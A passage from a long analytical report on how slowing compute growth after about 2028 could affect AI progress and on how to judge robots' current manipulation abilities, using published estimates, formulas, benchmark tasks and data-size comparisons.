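So far, events have gone against the argument. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2 times between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and its president has testified that it would roughly triple in 2026, to $50 billion. Anthropic's lenders also committed much of their money before its revenue jumped, without waiting for its earlier data centers to pay off.

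But the longest waits in the argument are for new chip factories, and the labs have mostly avoided those waits by taking compute and wafers from other users. As those sources run out, around 2028 or 2029, lead times should matter more. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. Ordering four years ahead is therefore much riskier than ordering six months ahead. A lab could still protect its training runs for a year or two by giving them a larger share of its compute.

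## Working out what slower compute growth does to capabilities

AI will keep improving even if compute growth slows around 2028 or 2029, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance and the stock of chips grows even when sales are flat. How much progress slows depends largely on whether those efficiency gains would continue without a fast-growing supply of chips for experiments.

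### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method gets the same result with a third of the FLOP, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute combines this with the number of chips:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose a lab's compute grows 4 times a year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, and efficiency triples each year. Effective compute then grows 12 times a year. If compute growth falls to 1.5 times and efficiency still triples, effective compute grows 4.5 times. (The world's chip total would grow by roughly 1.5 times a year from 2028 to 2033 if AI spending stayed flat after 2027.)

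A fall from 12 to 4.5 sounds like a loss of nearly two-thirds. But each doubling of compute has added about the same amount to AI test scores, so the comparison should use logarithms:

log 4.5 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.6.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, as what goes with each doubling of training compute. If the lab's compute growth slows from 12 times a year to 4.5 times, its yearly gain therefore falls from about 16 points to about 10, or about 60% of its former pace. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its later Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart.

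### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers usually measure efficiency as a residual, meaning the improvement in AI that growth in compute doesn't explain. The estimates vary a lot. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that efficiency tripled each year in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that it grew 2.5 times a year for frontier models and 1.5 times for small ones. For the whole training process, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37, and Anson Ho (2026) estimated 10 times.

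The next table repeats the calculation for each of these rates.

| Growth in efficiency a year | Effective compute growth if compute grows 4 times | If compute grows 1.5 times | Share of former pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6 times | 2.3 times | 45% |
| 2.5 times | 10 times | 3.8 times | 57% |
| 3 times | 12 times | 4.5 times | 61% |
| 3.5 times | 14 times | 5.3 times | 63% |
| 10 times | 40 times | 15 times | 73% |

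The share changes less than the estimates do, so the choice of rate isn't the main source of uncertainty.

Falling prices are weak evidence for the faster rates. Epoch AI estimates that a fixed level of performance becomes 13 times cheaper each year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. The estimate covers the cost of running a finished model, not of training one, and some of the fall comes from cheaper chips. It also rests on a single multiple-choice science test.

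### Whether efficiency can rise without more compute

All these shares depend on the assumption that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate when compute growth slows. Gundlach and colleagues found larger gains for bigger models, which casts doubt on that assumption. Some of what counts as efficiency may therefore appear only when a lab has more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

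capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving A from 10 to 20 adds nothing until the lab gets more compute.

They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Labs may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected ever more compute and had little reason to look for anything else. If compute stopped growing, labs could look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do.

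Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, leans towards the view that algorithmic progress needs compute. It argues that the most important new algorithms are general methods that let developers use more compute, and cites some evidence that researchers need growing compute to find them. It calls this dependence on compute a "key uncertainty", because capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute isn't the bottleneck.

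If efficiency depends entirely on compute, its growth slows in the same proportion as compute growth, and the lab progresses at only log 1.5 ÷ log 4, or 29%, of its former pace. A capability that was two years away at the old pace would then take 6.8 years, compared with 3.3 years if efficiency growth were unaffected.

### How easily researchers can replace compute

Which of these is closer to the truth depends partly on whether researchers, human or AI, can make up for missing compute. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Let K be the compute available for research, L the amount of research labour, and R the research effort they produce together. With equal weights,

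R = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

A high σ means one input can easily replace the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. Below 1, there is a limit to how much extra labour can achieve unless compute grows too. In the table, K, L and R all start at 1.

| σ | R with 10 times the labour | R with 100 times the labour | Labour needed to offset losing half the compute |
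|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy substitution) | 4.3 | 30 | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 2 times |
| 0.5 (poor substitution) | 1.82 | 1.98 | no amount is enough |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the labs responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute can easily replace researchers. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that when researchers' pay doubled relative to the price of compute, labs used about six times as much compute per employee.

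In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those tests take more compute as the best models grow. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

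They repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test. That description is generous, since the first column's estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line at 1. The estimate for 2020 onward has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1 too.

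The second column has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year. That makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did. The study is useful mainly for showing how much the result depends on what researchers need compute for.

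### Whether AI researchers could get round a shortage

The question matters most if AI systems take over AI research. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more of these systems, which would find still better algorithms. If progress keeps accelerating without new chips, people call it a software intelligence explosion.

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has argued that a lack of compute wouldn't stop it. Whitfill and Wu give the main reasons. Researchers with plenty of time can design experiments more carefully and run only the most promising ones. They can also experiment on small models and extrapolate. If results from a model a thousandth of the size reliably carry over, the compute for one full-size experiment is enough for a thousand small ones. And if AI systems became better than people at extrapolating, researchers could run more useful experiments without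 any more chips.

Sceptics reply that ideas eventually have to be tested at a large scale. Efficiency gains don't make this testing easier if the lab uses them to build a better frontier model, because the experiments then have to grow with the model. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one so much easier that progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed staff of human researchers. They find this fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, the requirement is much weaker, and earlier research suggests that AI might meet it.

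Even with a ceiling on research effort, progress could speed up for a while. In the example with a σ of 0.5, a hundred times as much labour nearly doubled research effort, which would matter a great deal over a few years. Newer theory hasn't settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI replaces human researchers but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

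### Time horizons under a slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's study is the most direct attempt to estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay AI capabilities. It uses a measure called the time horizon, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's compute for training and experiments grew at a steady rate.

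Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on effective training compute, and that efficiency improves only through experiments that use compute. New ideas get harder to find, so efficiency keeps growing steadily only if the compute for experiments does too. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total compute, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other. This is the pessimistic case from earlier, in which a lab keeps 29% of its pace.

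They checked the link between training compute and the horizon in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. Models trained with ten times the compute had horizons about 2.8 times as long, and a single slope fitted both families well, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the first assumption but doesn't test the second, that efficiency depends on compute alone.

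The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, reported by The Information in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

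Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, so that halving compute growth reduces the growth of the horizon by 45% instead of 50%. Allowing for the levelling-off has a large effect, lengthening the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

The method is more useful than the calendar dates, because the data stop in 2025. If models improve faster than the old trend before 2028, more milestones will arrive before the slowdown and will not be delayed. The model also assumes that AI systems cannot improve algorithms without more compute. If they can, the estimated delays are too long.

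### Whether the research loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how close AI research is to accelerating without extra people or chips. In their model, better AI raises research effort, research effort raises efficiency, and efficiency makes AI better. The strength of the loop is the product of three responses:

- Efficiency grows about 1% for each 1% of growth in research effort, since both have roughly tripled each year.
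- Research effort rises by some percentage, x, for each extra ECI point.
- The ECI rises about 6.5 points for each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of efficiency, assuming that efficiency counts as much as compute.

The strength of the feedback loop is 1 × x × 6.5, where x is the productivity gain per point of capability. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the loop strength is more than 1, so x has to be more than about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is 9% a point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the real figure is probably lower, because people overestimate how much AI helps them and engineering is only part of research, but they also think it has been rising.

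A loop of 0.6 still multiplies an initial improvement by 2.5, because that improvement leads to a second one 0.6 times as large, then a third 0.36 times as large, and so on. The loop would amplify a slowdown in compute or hiring in the same way.

The 15% threshold depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. But research effort has probably also been growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and Epoch AI found in October that its researchers' use of these agents was doubling roughly every month.

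One experiment suggests that AI agents still run out of good ideas quickly. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more. In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

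### The pace after 2028

In the central chip forecast, the world's total compute grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year between 2029 and 2033, and by then the leading labs can't raise their share much further. The table compares the pace of progress at this and other growth rates with the pace when compute grew by a factor of 4 a year.

| Growth in compute a year | Efficiency still triples | Efficiency slows in proportion |
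|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 72% | 50% |
| 1.7 times | 66% | 38% |
| 1.5 times | 61% | 29% |
| None | 44% | 0% |

About half the former pace is a reasonable central estimate, since the evidence doesn't clearly favour either column. A forecaster should give a separate probability to a research loop strong enough to speed progress up despite the slowdown, because a slightly higher average wouldn't represent that outcome well.

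### Training, experiments and serving users

How long a lab can protect its training runs from a shortage depends on how it divides its compute. In 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, by the Epoch AI estimate above, and the rest went to experiments. If a lab with that split stopped gaining compute, it could still make its next final run four times as large by cutting experiments by a third. A second fourfold increase would take more compute than the lab has. Running fewer experiments would also slow later gains in efficiency.

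Frontier training runs could also take a larger share of the world's AI chips. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the installed capacity of leading AI chips while it operates. It projects that training compute will grow by a factor of 4–5 a year and installed capacity by a factor of 2.3. At those rates a single run would need all of that capacity after about five and a half years, though competition for chips from paying customers would stop the trend much earlier.

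Serving those customers is already difficult. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens (short pieces of text) the world's Blackwell chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. At the end of 2025, they could produce about 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000, which are more typical of AI agents. Longer requests are slower because the chips have to keep rereading more stored text from memory. Capacity was growing 3.4 times a year and demand about 10 times, although the demand figure comes from rough proxies such as Google's token counts.

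More recent figures for capacity are higher. The 4.6-fold growth in agentic capacity mentioned earlier, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute, comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored text. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the findings, dates the growth to between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 and gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Blackwell chips caused most of the difference between the two rates. They provided 73% of the agentic capacity but only half of the peak compute, because they have more and faster memory and better links between chips.

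That growth will probably slow. Replacing an H200 with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, multiplies agentic capacity by eight, but moving from the GB300 to the next generation, Rubin, multiplies it by only about 2.2. The index also measures potential rather than actual performance, and in a test with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 produced about half as much as predicted.

Even if capacity kept growing 4.6 times a year, tenfold annual growth in demand would more than double the ratio of demand to capacity each year. Epoch AI expects frontier models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models, which should soon match today's best. This kind of shortage limits how widely people use the best AI more than it limits what that AI can do.

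The compute available for running models can still affect capabilities, because AI agents that do research need the same chips as customers. *AI in 2030* also notes that developers increasingly use compute to generate training data for reasoning models. A lab can get more research done either by improving a model or by running more copies of it. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, which rest on old data, running 4.6 times as many copies helps AI research as much as using a model that is 5 to 10 ECI points better. A lab that can't do a bigger training run could still expand its research by running more copies, as long as it had enough compute left for their experiments.

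## Judging what robots can do with their hands today

Chips, power and money limit how much AI the world can run, but physical work also needs a robot that can control its body. Robots have improved much faster at running than at using their hands. In August 2026 a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, according to Live Science (2026). Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reported that humanoids at the same games struggled to hammer nails.

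### Why handling objects is harder than running

When a robot runs or dances, its surroundings barely react. Brian Machado, who heads the robot company Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that "the floor doesn't do anything". But a robot that picks something up has to cope with an object that can slip, bend, spill or break.

Small errors also matter less when a robot runs than when it uses its hands. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of published robot demonstrations, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. It also has to grip the glass firmly enough to hold it without breaking it.

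People judge force largely by touch, and robot hands have nothing close to a human hand's sense of touch. The roboticist Benjie Holson writes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that people who steer robots remotely to record training data usually can't feel the forces either, which limits what a robot can learn from them.

Soft objects are harder still because they can take so many shapes. Holson notes that a wooden block rests on one of six sides, while a towel can bunch up in countless ways. The towel also changes shape whenever the robot pulls on it.

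A camera can't show a robot everything it needs to know, such as how tight a jar's lid is or where the sleeve runs inside a crumpled shirt. Often the robot can find out only by trying, and then it has to notice if the attempt failed. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the hardest part of a job such as loading a dishwasher is noticing a failure and working out what to do next.

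### How small errors add up

Most useful jobs consist of many small steps. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job, then

chance of finishing = pⁿ.

A robot that succeeds at 98% of steps sounds reliable, but it finishes a 20-step job only 67% of the time.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
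| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The formula treats failures as independent, but they tend to cluster because an awkward object makes several steps harder at once. A robot with the same average success per step would therefore finish somewhat more jobs than the table shows.

Recovering from mistakes helps much more. Suppose a robot fails at 2% of steps but notices and repairs half of those failures. Then only 1% of steps ruin the job, and the robot's chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 67% to 82%. A clumsy robot that recovers well can therefore be more useful than a precise one that carries on after dropping something.

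### Six questions to ask about a demonstration

Companies publish most evidence about robots as short videos, which can be genuine and still misleading. Six questions help in judging them:

1. Was a person controlling the robot? In October 2024 Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event, apparently under the remote control of human operators (this is called teleoperation). Such a demonstration shows that the hardware can do the job, but very little about the software.
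2. How many attempts failed? A video may show the best of fifty takes. Even ten successes in a row are weak evidence, because a robot that works only 74% of the time will manage that about once in twenty tries. Ruling out a success rate below 99% with the same confidence takes about 300 successes in a row.
3. How fast was it compared with a person? Companies sometimes speed up their videos by as much as ten times. Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically 3–10 times slower than people, and argue that long working hours make up for it. But a robot that works 20 hours a day instead of 8 makes up only for being 2.5 times slower. Speed matters less in a home, where the robot can work while its owner is out.
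4. Were the place and the objects new to it? Rivière and Denain consider this the main obstacle to wider use, and say nobody should assume that a skill carries over unless the demonstration shows it.
5. How much training did the task take? Google DeepMind recorded 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, and it succeeded 70% of the time. That much effort can make sense for one job in a factory, but a home has hundreds of jobs.
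6. How long did it run unattended? A short video leaves no time for rare errors or overheating. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for 5–15 minutes before it needs a 10-minute rest, according to an analyst at SemiAnalysis.

DYNA Robotics does well on several of these. It reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, at about 60% of human speed and with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. But napkins are flat, simple and nearly identical, so the result shows little about how the robot would handle mixed laundry.

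### Holson's fifteen household tasks

Holson, who used to work at Google X and is now at OpenAI, published a list of 15 household tasks in September 2025, with three each for doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet cleaning. He chose tasks he thought required better touch, force control or precision than robots had. A robot had to do each task autonomously in an uncut, real-time video, and could take up to ten times as long as he did. He expected it to be a year or a year and a half before robots could do the hardest tasks.

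Within four months, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (December 22, 2025) reported success at 10 of the 15 tasks. The company's robots went through a self-closing door, made a peanut butter sandwich, washed a greasy pan and turned a sock inside out. They used a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

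The table puts the six questions to these 10 tasks.

| Question | Physical Intelligence's 10 tasks |
|---|---|
| Human control | None; a trained model controlled the robot |
| Failed attempts | 48% on average |
| Speed | Mostly 4–10 times slower than a person |
| New places or objects | Little or no evidence |
| Training for each task | Under 9 hours of recordings for most |
| Time unattended | One short task at a time |

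The average attempt got 72% of the way through its task. That average counts the 52% of attempts that succeeded as 100%, so the failed attempts got only about 42% of the way on average. If we assume a typical task has ten steps, a 52% success rate would mean that each step succeeded about 94% of the time. Raising the overall rate to 95% would require each step to succeed 99.5% of the time, with about a twelfth as many failures per step.

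It is more doubtful that the robots could do the same tasks elsewhere. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that particular lock. Holson visited the company and was very impressed, but he told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that the robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock.

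Some of the tasks were also a little easier than the ones Holson set. He wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand, after which it would find the right one and turn it in the lock without putting the keys down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked its key up from a table. Folding an inside-out T-shirt took about twenty times as long as a person needs, by Rivière and Denain's estimate, which would exceed Holson's limit. The company also peeled an orange, but it used a tool and didn't count that as a success. (Scientific American credits it with 11 tasks, possibly because it includes the orange.)

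The most surprising result is that Physical Intelligence's robots can spread peanut butter and turn a key without force sensors, which Holson had expected both tasks to require. Cameras on the robots' wrists show how the rubber fingertips and the object bend under pressure, and the model can estimate the force from that. So a lack of good touch sensors is less of an obstacle than Holson thought, at least for tasks where the camera has a clear view of the fingers.

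### The harder list

Two other groups completed one task each. IHMC Robotics got a robot through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics got one to roll up matching socks. In January 2026, Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* listed three of the original 15 tasks as still undone: going through a self-closing push door, hanging up a dress shirt, and peeling an orange without a tool. The stricter version of the key task also remained undone.

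A robot may have completed the orange task since then. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place* (2026) reported in April that a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era had peeled an orange by hand, and had beaten Physical Intelligence's times by 25% on the key task and 30% on the sock task. The report reads like a company announcement, so the claim needs confirmation from Holson.

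In January Holson also set 15 harder tasks. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail, putting a cover on a duvet and turning to page 67 of a paperback. Some require fast movement, which none of the first 15 did. Others are longer. To take out the trash, for example, a robot has to pull the bag from its can, carry it through a door, down some steps and through a gate, put it in the outdoor bin and pull the bin to the curb.

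Holson still allows a robot ten times as long as he took, which is 46 minutes for the duvet. But he dropped the rule that videos must run at normal speed, joking that it was impossible to make robot companies follow it, so anyone watching the next round will have to check each video's speed.

By early September, more than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of the new tasks. Progress has been slower than on the first list, but that isn't strong evidence that the tasks are beyond robots' current abilities. Companies may have been working on other things, and Physical Intelligence says that even its 10 tasks were not a focused research project. The Beijing robots' trouble with nails is better evidence because they had attempted the task.

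For long tasks, a robot also needs a record of what it has already done. Physical Intelligence's latest model can store up to 15 minutes of memory by turning its observations into text. That is enough for most of Holson's tasks at human speed, but a robot working ten times slower would need more than 15 minutes of memory for the duvet task.

### Learning a task from one demonstration

In August 2026 two companies said their models could learn a new task from a single demonstration instead of hours of recordings. All the performance figures come from the companies themselves.

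Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that attempts a task after a demonstration of 3–12 seconds, without further training. On 10 short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. After a very small amount of training on five minutes of recordings per task, the average rose to 83%. Physical Intelligence used about eight hours of recordings for its sock task, nearly a hundred times as much, although that task is harder than opening a jar.

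The model had already trained for more than eight months on recordings from homes, warehouses, factories and other places, so it didn't learn these tasks from scratch. Generalist says it did not deliberately include the test tasks in that training, but the recordings cover about 1.9 million scenes, and some may have shown similar tasks. Generalist acknowledges that skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than those learned through further training.

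In another test, Generalist gave the model two separate demonstrations, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it, and the model did both in a row. This could be an easy way to build up longer jobs. But if each part worked 59% of the time, both would work only 35% of the time, and adding a third part would reduce that to 21%.

Skild AI's model, S1, attempts much longer tasks. NVIDIA, whose technology Skild uses, says S1 can perform unfamiliar tasks of up to ten minutes, such as potting a plant or making pancakes, after one video demonstration. In one test, the robot was potting a plant by itself 11 minutes after the team recorded the demonstration. In Skild's tests, S1 succeeded at about 66% of steps, compared with 9% for a similar system.

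Skild AI argues that long tasks test abilities that short ones mostly don't, including keeping track of progress and recovering from mistakes. That is a good reason to use them, but S1's 66% score measures steps rather than whole tasks. If failures were independent, a robot that succeeded at 66% of steps would finish a ten-step task without an error only about 1.6% of the time. The score also includes help with recovery, according to The Rundown AI, so the share of tasks that S1 completes unaided is unknown. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* (2026) reports that Skild has not published a paper and that outsiders can't test the model.

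Generalist's 59% can't be compared with Skild's 66%, because Generalist's figure is the share of short tasks completed and Skild's is the share of steps completed within long tasks.

Learning from one demonstration is also not entirely new. Academic researchers taught a robot 1,000 tasks in a day with one demonstration each, according to a Fox News account of their paper in *Science Robotics*. Generalist says earlier systems of this kind worked only with particular objects, types of task or sensors, and that its own model has no such restrictions.

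Robots are much more reliable when developers train them at length for one task. In April Generalist claimed a 99% success rate for its previous model, GEN-1, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). On these figures, a robot can learn a task quickly or do it reliably, but not yet both. Robots in commercial use may also still need people to step in. One business that uses Physical Intelligence's models reports that success rates have improved with each version, but it still has a "remote intervention team".

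### What outside tests add

A company testing its own robots chooses the tasks, objects and lighting, and decides which results to publish. A shared test removes most of that freedom. The Beijing games were one such test. Half of their 50 events were tasks other than sports, such as sorting books, laying bricks and picking up beans with tweezers. Roberts says these events exposed difficulties that sports don't, such as a cable at the wrong angle or a package that shifts unexpectedly.

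The games probably understate what the best robots can do with their hands, though, because only humanoids with two legs and their own power supply could enter. Many of the best results in manipulation come from arms mounted on a table or a wheeled base, which don't have to balance.

Other shared tests focus on the software. RoboArena and RoboChallenge run models from different developers on real robots under the same conditions. BEHAVIOR, from Stanford University, defines 1,000 household tasks in a simulator, so researchers can repeat a test exactly. Even the best systems struggled with the length and complexity of those tasks, according to Stanford's *Announcing the 1st BEHAVIOR Challenge @ NeurIPS 2025* (2025). Simulators reproduce contact and soft materials imperfectly, so a good score would still need to be checked on a real robot.

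A visitor to a working site can also learn things that a video leaves out. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot made by the Chinese company Galbot fetch boxes in a pharmaceutical warehouse. The robot took about 40 seconds per box, and the company had to train it for five minutes on every new product. Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast.

Rivière and Denain's review covers the widest range of tasks, although it relies on published demonstrations and interviews instead of new tests. In February 2026 they rated robots on 11 manipulation tasks, basing each rating on the type of robot that did the task best.

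| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking and placing warehouse goods |
| Reasonably reliable in the lab | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Severe limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Only parts of the task shown | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

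Robots do best where people can arrange the surroundings to suit them, as in a warehouse. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain say that robots there pick goods with more than 99% reliability. In homes, even the better results vary with the object. Physical Intelligence reports that its robots successfully fold T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time, but harder items such as jeans only 75%.

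The ratings predate the August results from Generalist and Skild, which directly concern the weakness Rivière and Denain emphasise, difficulty adapting to new tasks and objects. But success rates of 59% on short tasks and 66% on single steps are too low to justify moving any of the 11 tasks up the table without more evidence.

Furniture assembly is the closest of the 11 tasks to building the model car in Metaculus's definition of general AI. In the best furniture demonstration that Rivière and Denain found, a robot held planks in position while a person put in all the screws. A model car has smaller parts, but the robot has to build it only once. A robot that could do each of 100 steps 98% of the time would finish 13% of its attempts. That rate would be far too low for an assembly line, but a developer who let the robot try 20 times would have a 94% chance of at least one finished car.

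## Judging how fast manipulation can improve

Robots still handle objects slowly and unreliably. If they mainly lack training data, they could improve quickly, because companies can pay people to produce it. If they also need better hands and a sense of touch, progress will be slower, because hardware takes years to build and test.

### From camera image to movement

A good example of a vision-language-action model is the one Physical Intelligence presents in *π*0.6* (2025). Models of this kind work in a repeating cycle:

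1. The robot's cameras take pictures. The model receives them along with the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "fold the shirt".
2. A large neural network processes all of this. It has usually already learned from images and text on the internet, so it knows what a shirt looks like.
3. The network produces a short sequence of movements for the arms and grippers. Generalist's GEN-1.5 produces 100 movement commands a second, so half a second of motion takes 50.
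4. The robot makes the movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

Training begins with imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and developers adjust the network until it predicts the person's movements from the pictures. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, imitation alone can't make a robot better than its demonstrations. Imitation also teaches the robot little about recovering from mistakes, because a skilled operator makes few.

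The robot then practises. Physical Intelligence uses a method called RECAP, which *ExToken* (2026) summarises. The company records the robot's own attempts and trains a value function, which estimates at each moment how well the attempt will turn out. A movement's advantage is the change in that estimate:

advantage = expected result after the movement − expected result before it.

Suppose the value function gives the robot a 50% chance of folding a shirt. The robot finds a corner of the shirt and the chance rises to 70%, so the movement has an advantage of +20 points. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the chance had fallen to 30%, the advantage would have been −20. RECAP labels a movement good if its advantage passes a threshold and bad if it doesn't, and the model learns both kinds. When the robot is deployed, its operators ask the model only for good movements.

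Even failed attempts are useful, since they contain some good movements and clear examples of bad ones. The developers can then collect new attempts with the improved model and train again. But every attempt takes time on a real robot. An earlier system called QT-Opt learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real attempts. If we assume each attempt took ten seconds, that is about 1,600 hours of robot time for one skill.

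### The 100,000-year gap

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. Robots have no such supply, because few people ever had a reason to record the exact movements of a hand. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg put a number on the difference. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, reasoned as follows:

- A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the internet data behind a large AI model.
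- The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had collected in less than a year.
- At one year of data per year, a robot dataset of the same size would take 100,000 years.

Goldberg doesn't show how he converted text into years, but the result is plausible. Someone who read 250 words a minute nonstop would read about 130 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. That is roughly 17 trillion tokens, similar in size to the training data of recent large language models.

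The assumption that collection stays at one year of recording per year is much weaker, because collection is already faster than that. The next table converts several collections into years of nonstop recording. The figure for ABC-130K comes from Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*, Scale AI's from IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Genesis's from its own *GENE-26.5* (2026), Generalist's from its own *GEN-1*, and Physical Intelligence's from It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* The rest come from Goldberg.

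| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K, the largest open dataset of robots doing tasks | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| Physical Intelligence's first model | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Scale AI's robotics data | over 100,000 | 11 |
| Ambi Robotics' package-sorting robots | 190,000 | 22 |
| Genesis's gloves and video | over 200,000 | 23 |
| Generalist's wearable recorders, April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Video on YouTube | 310 million | 35,000 |
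| Goldberg's benchmark from language | 880 million | 100,000 |

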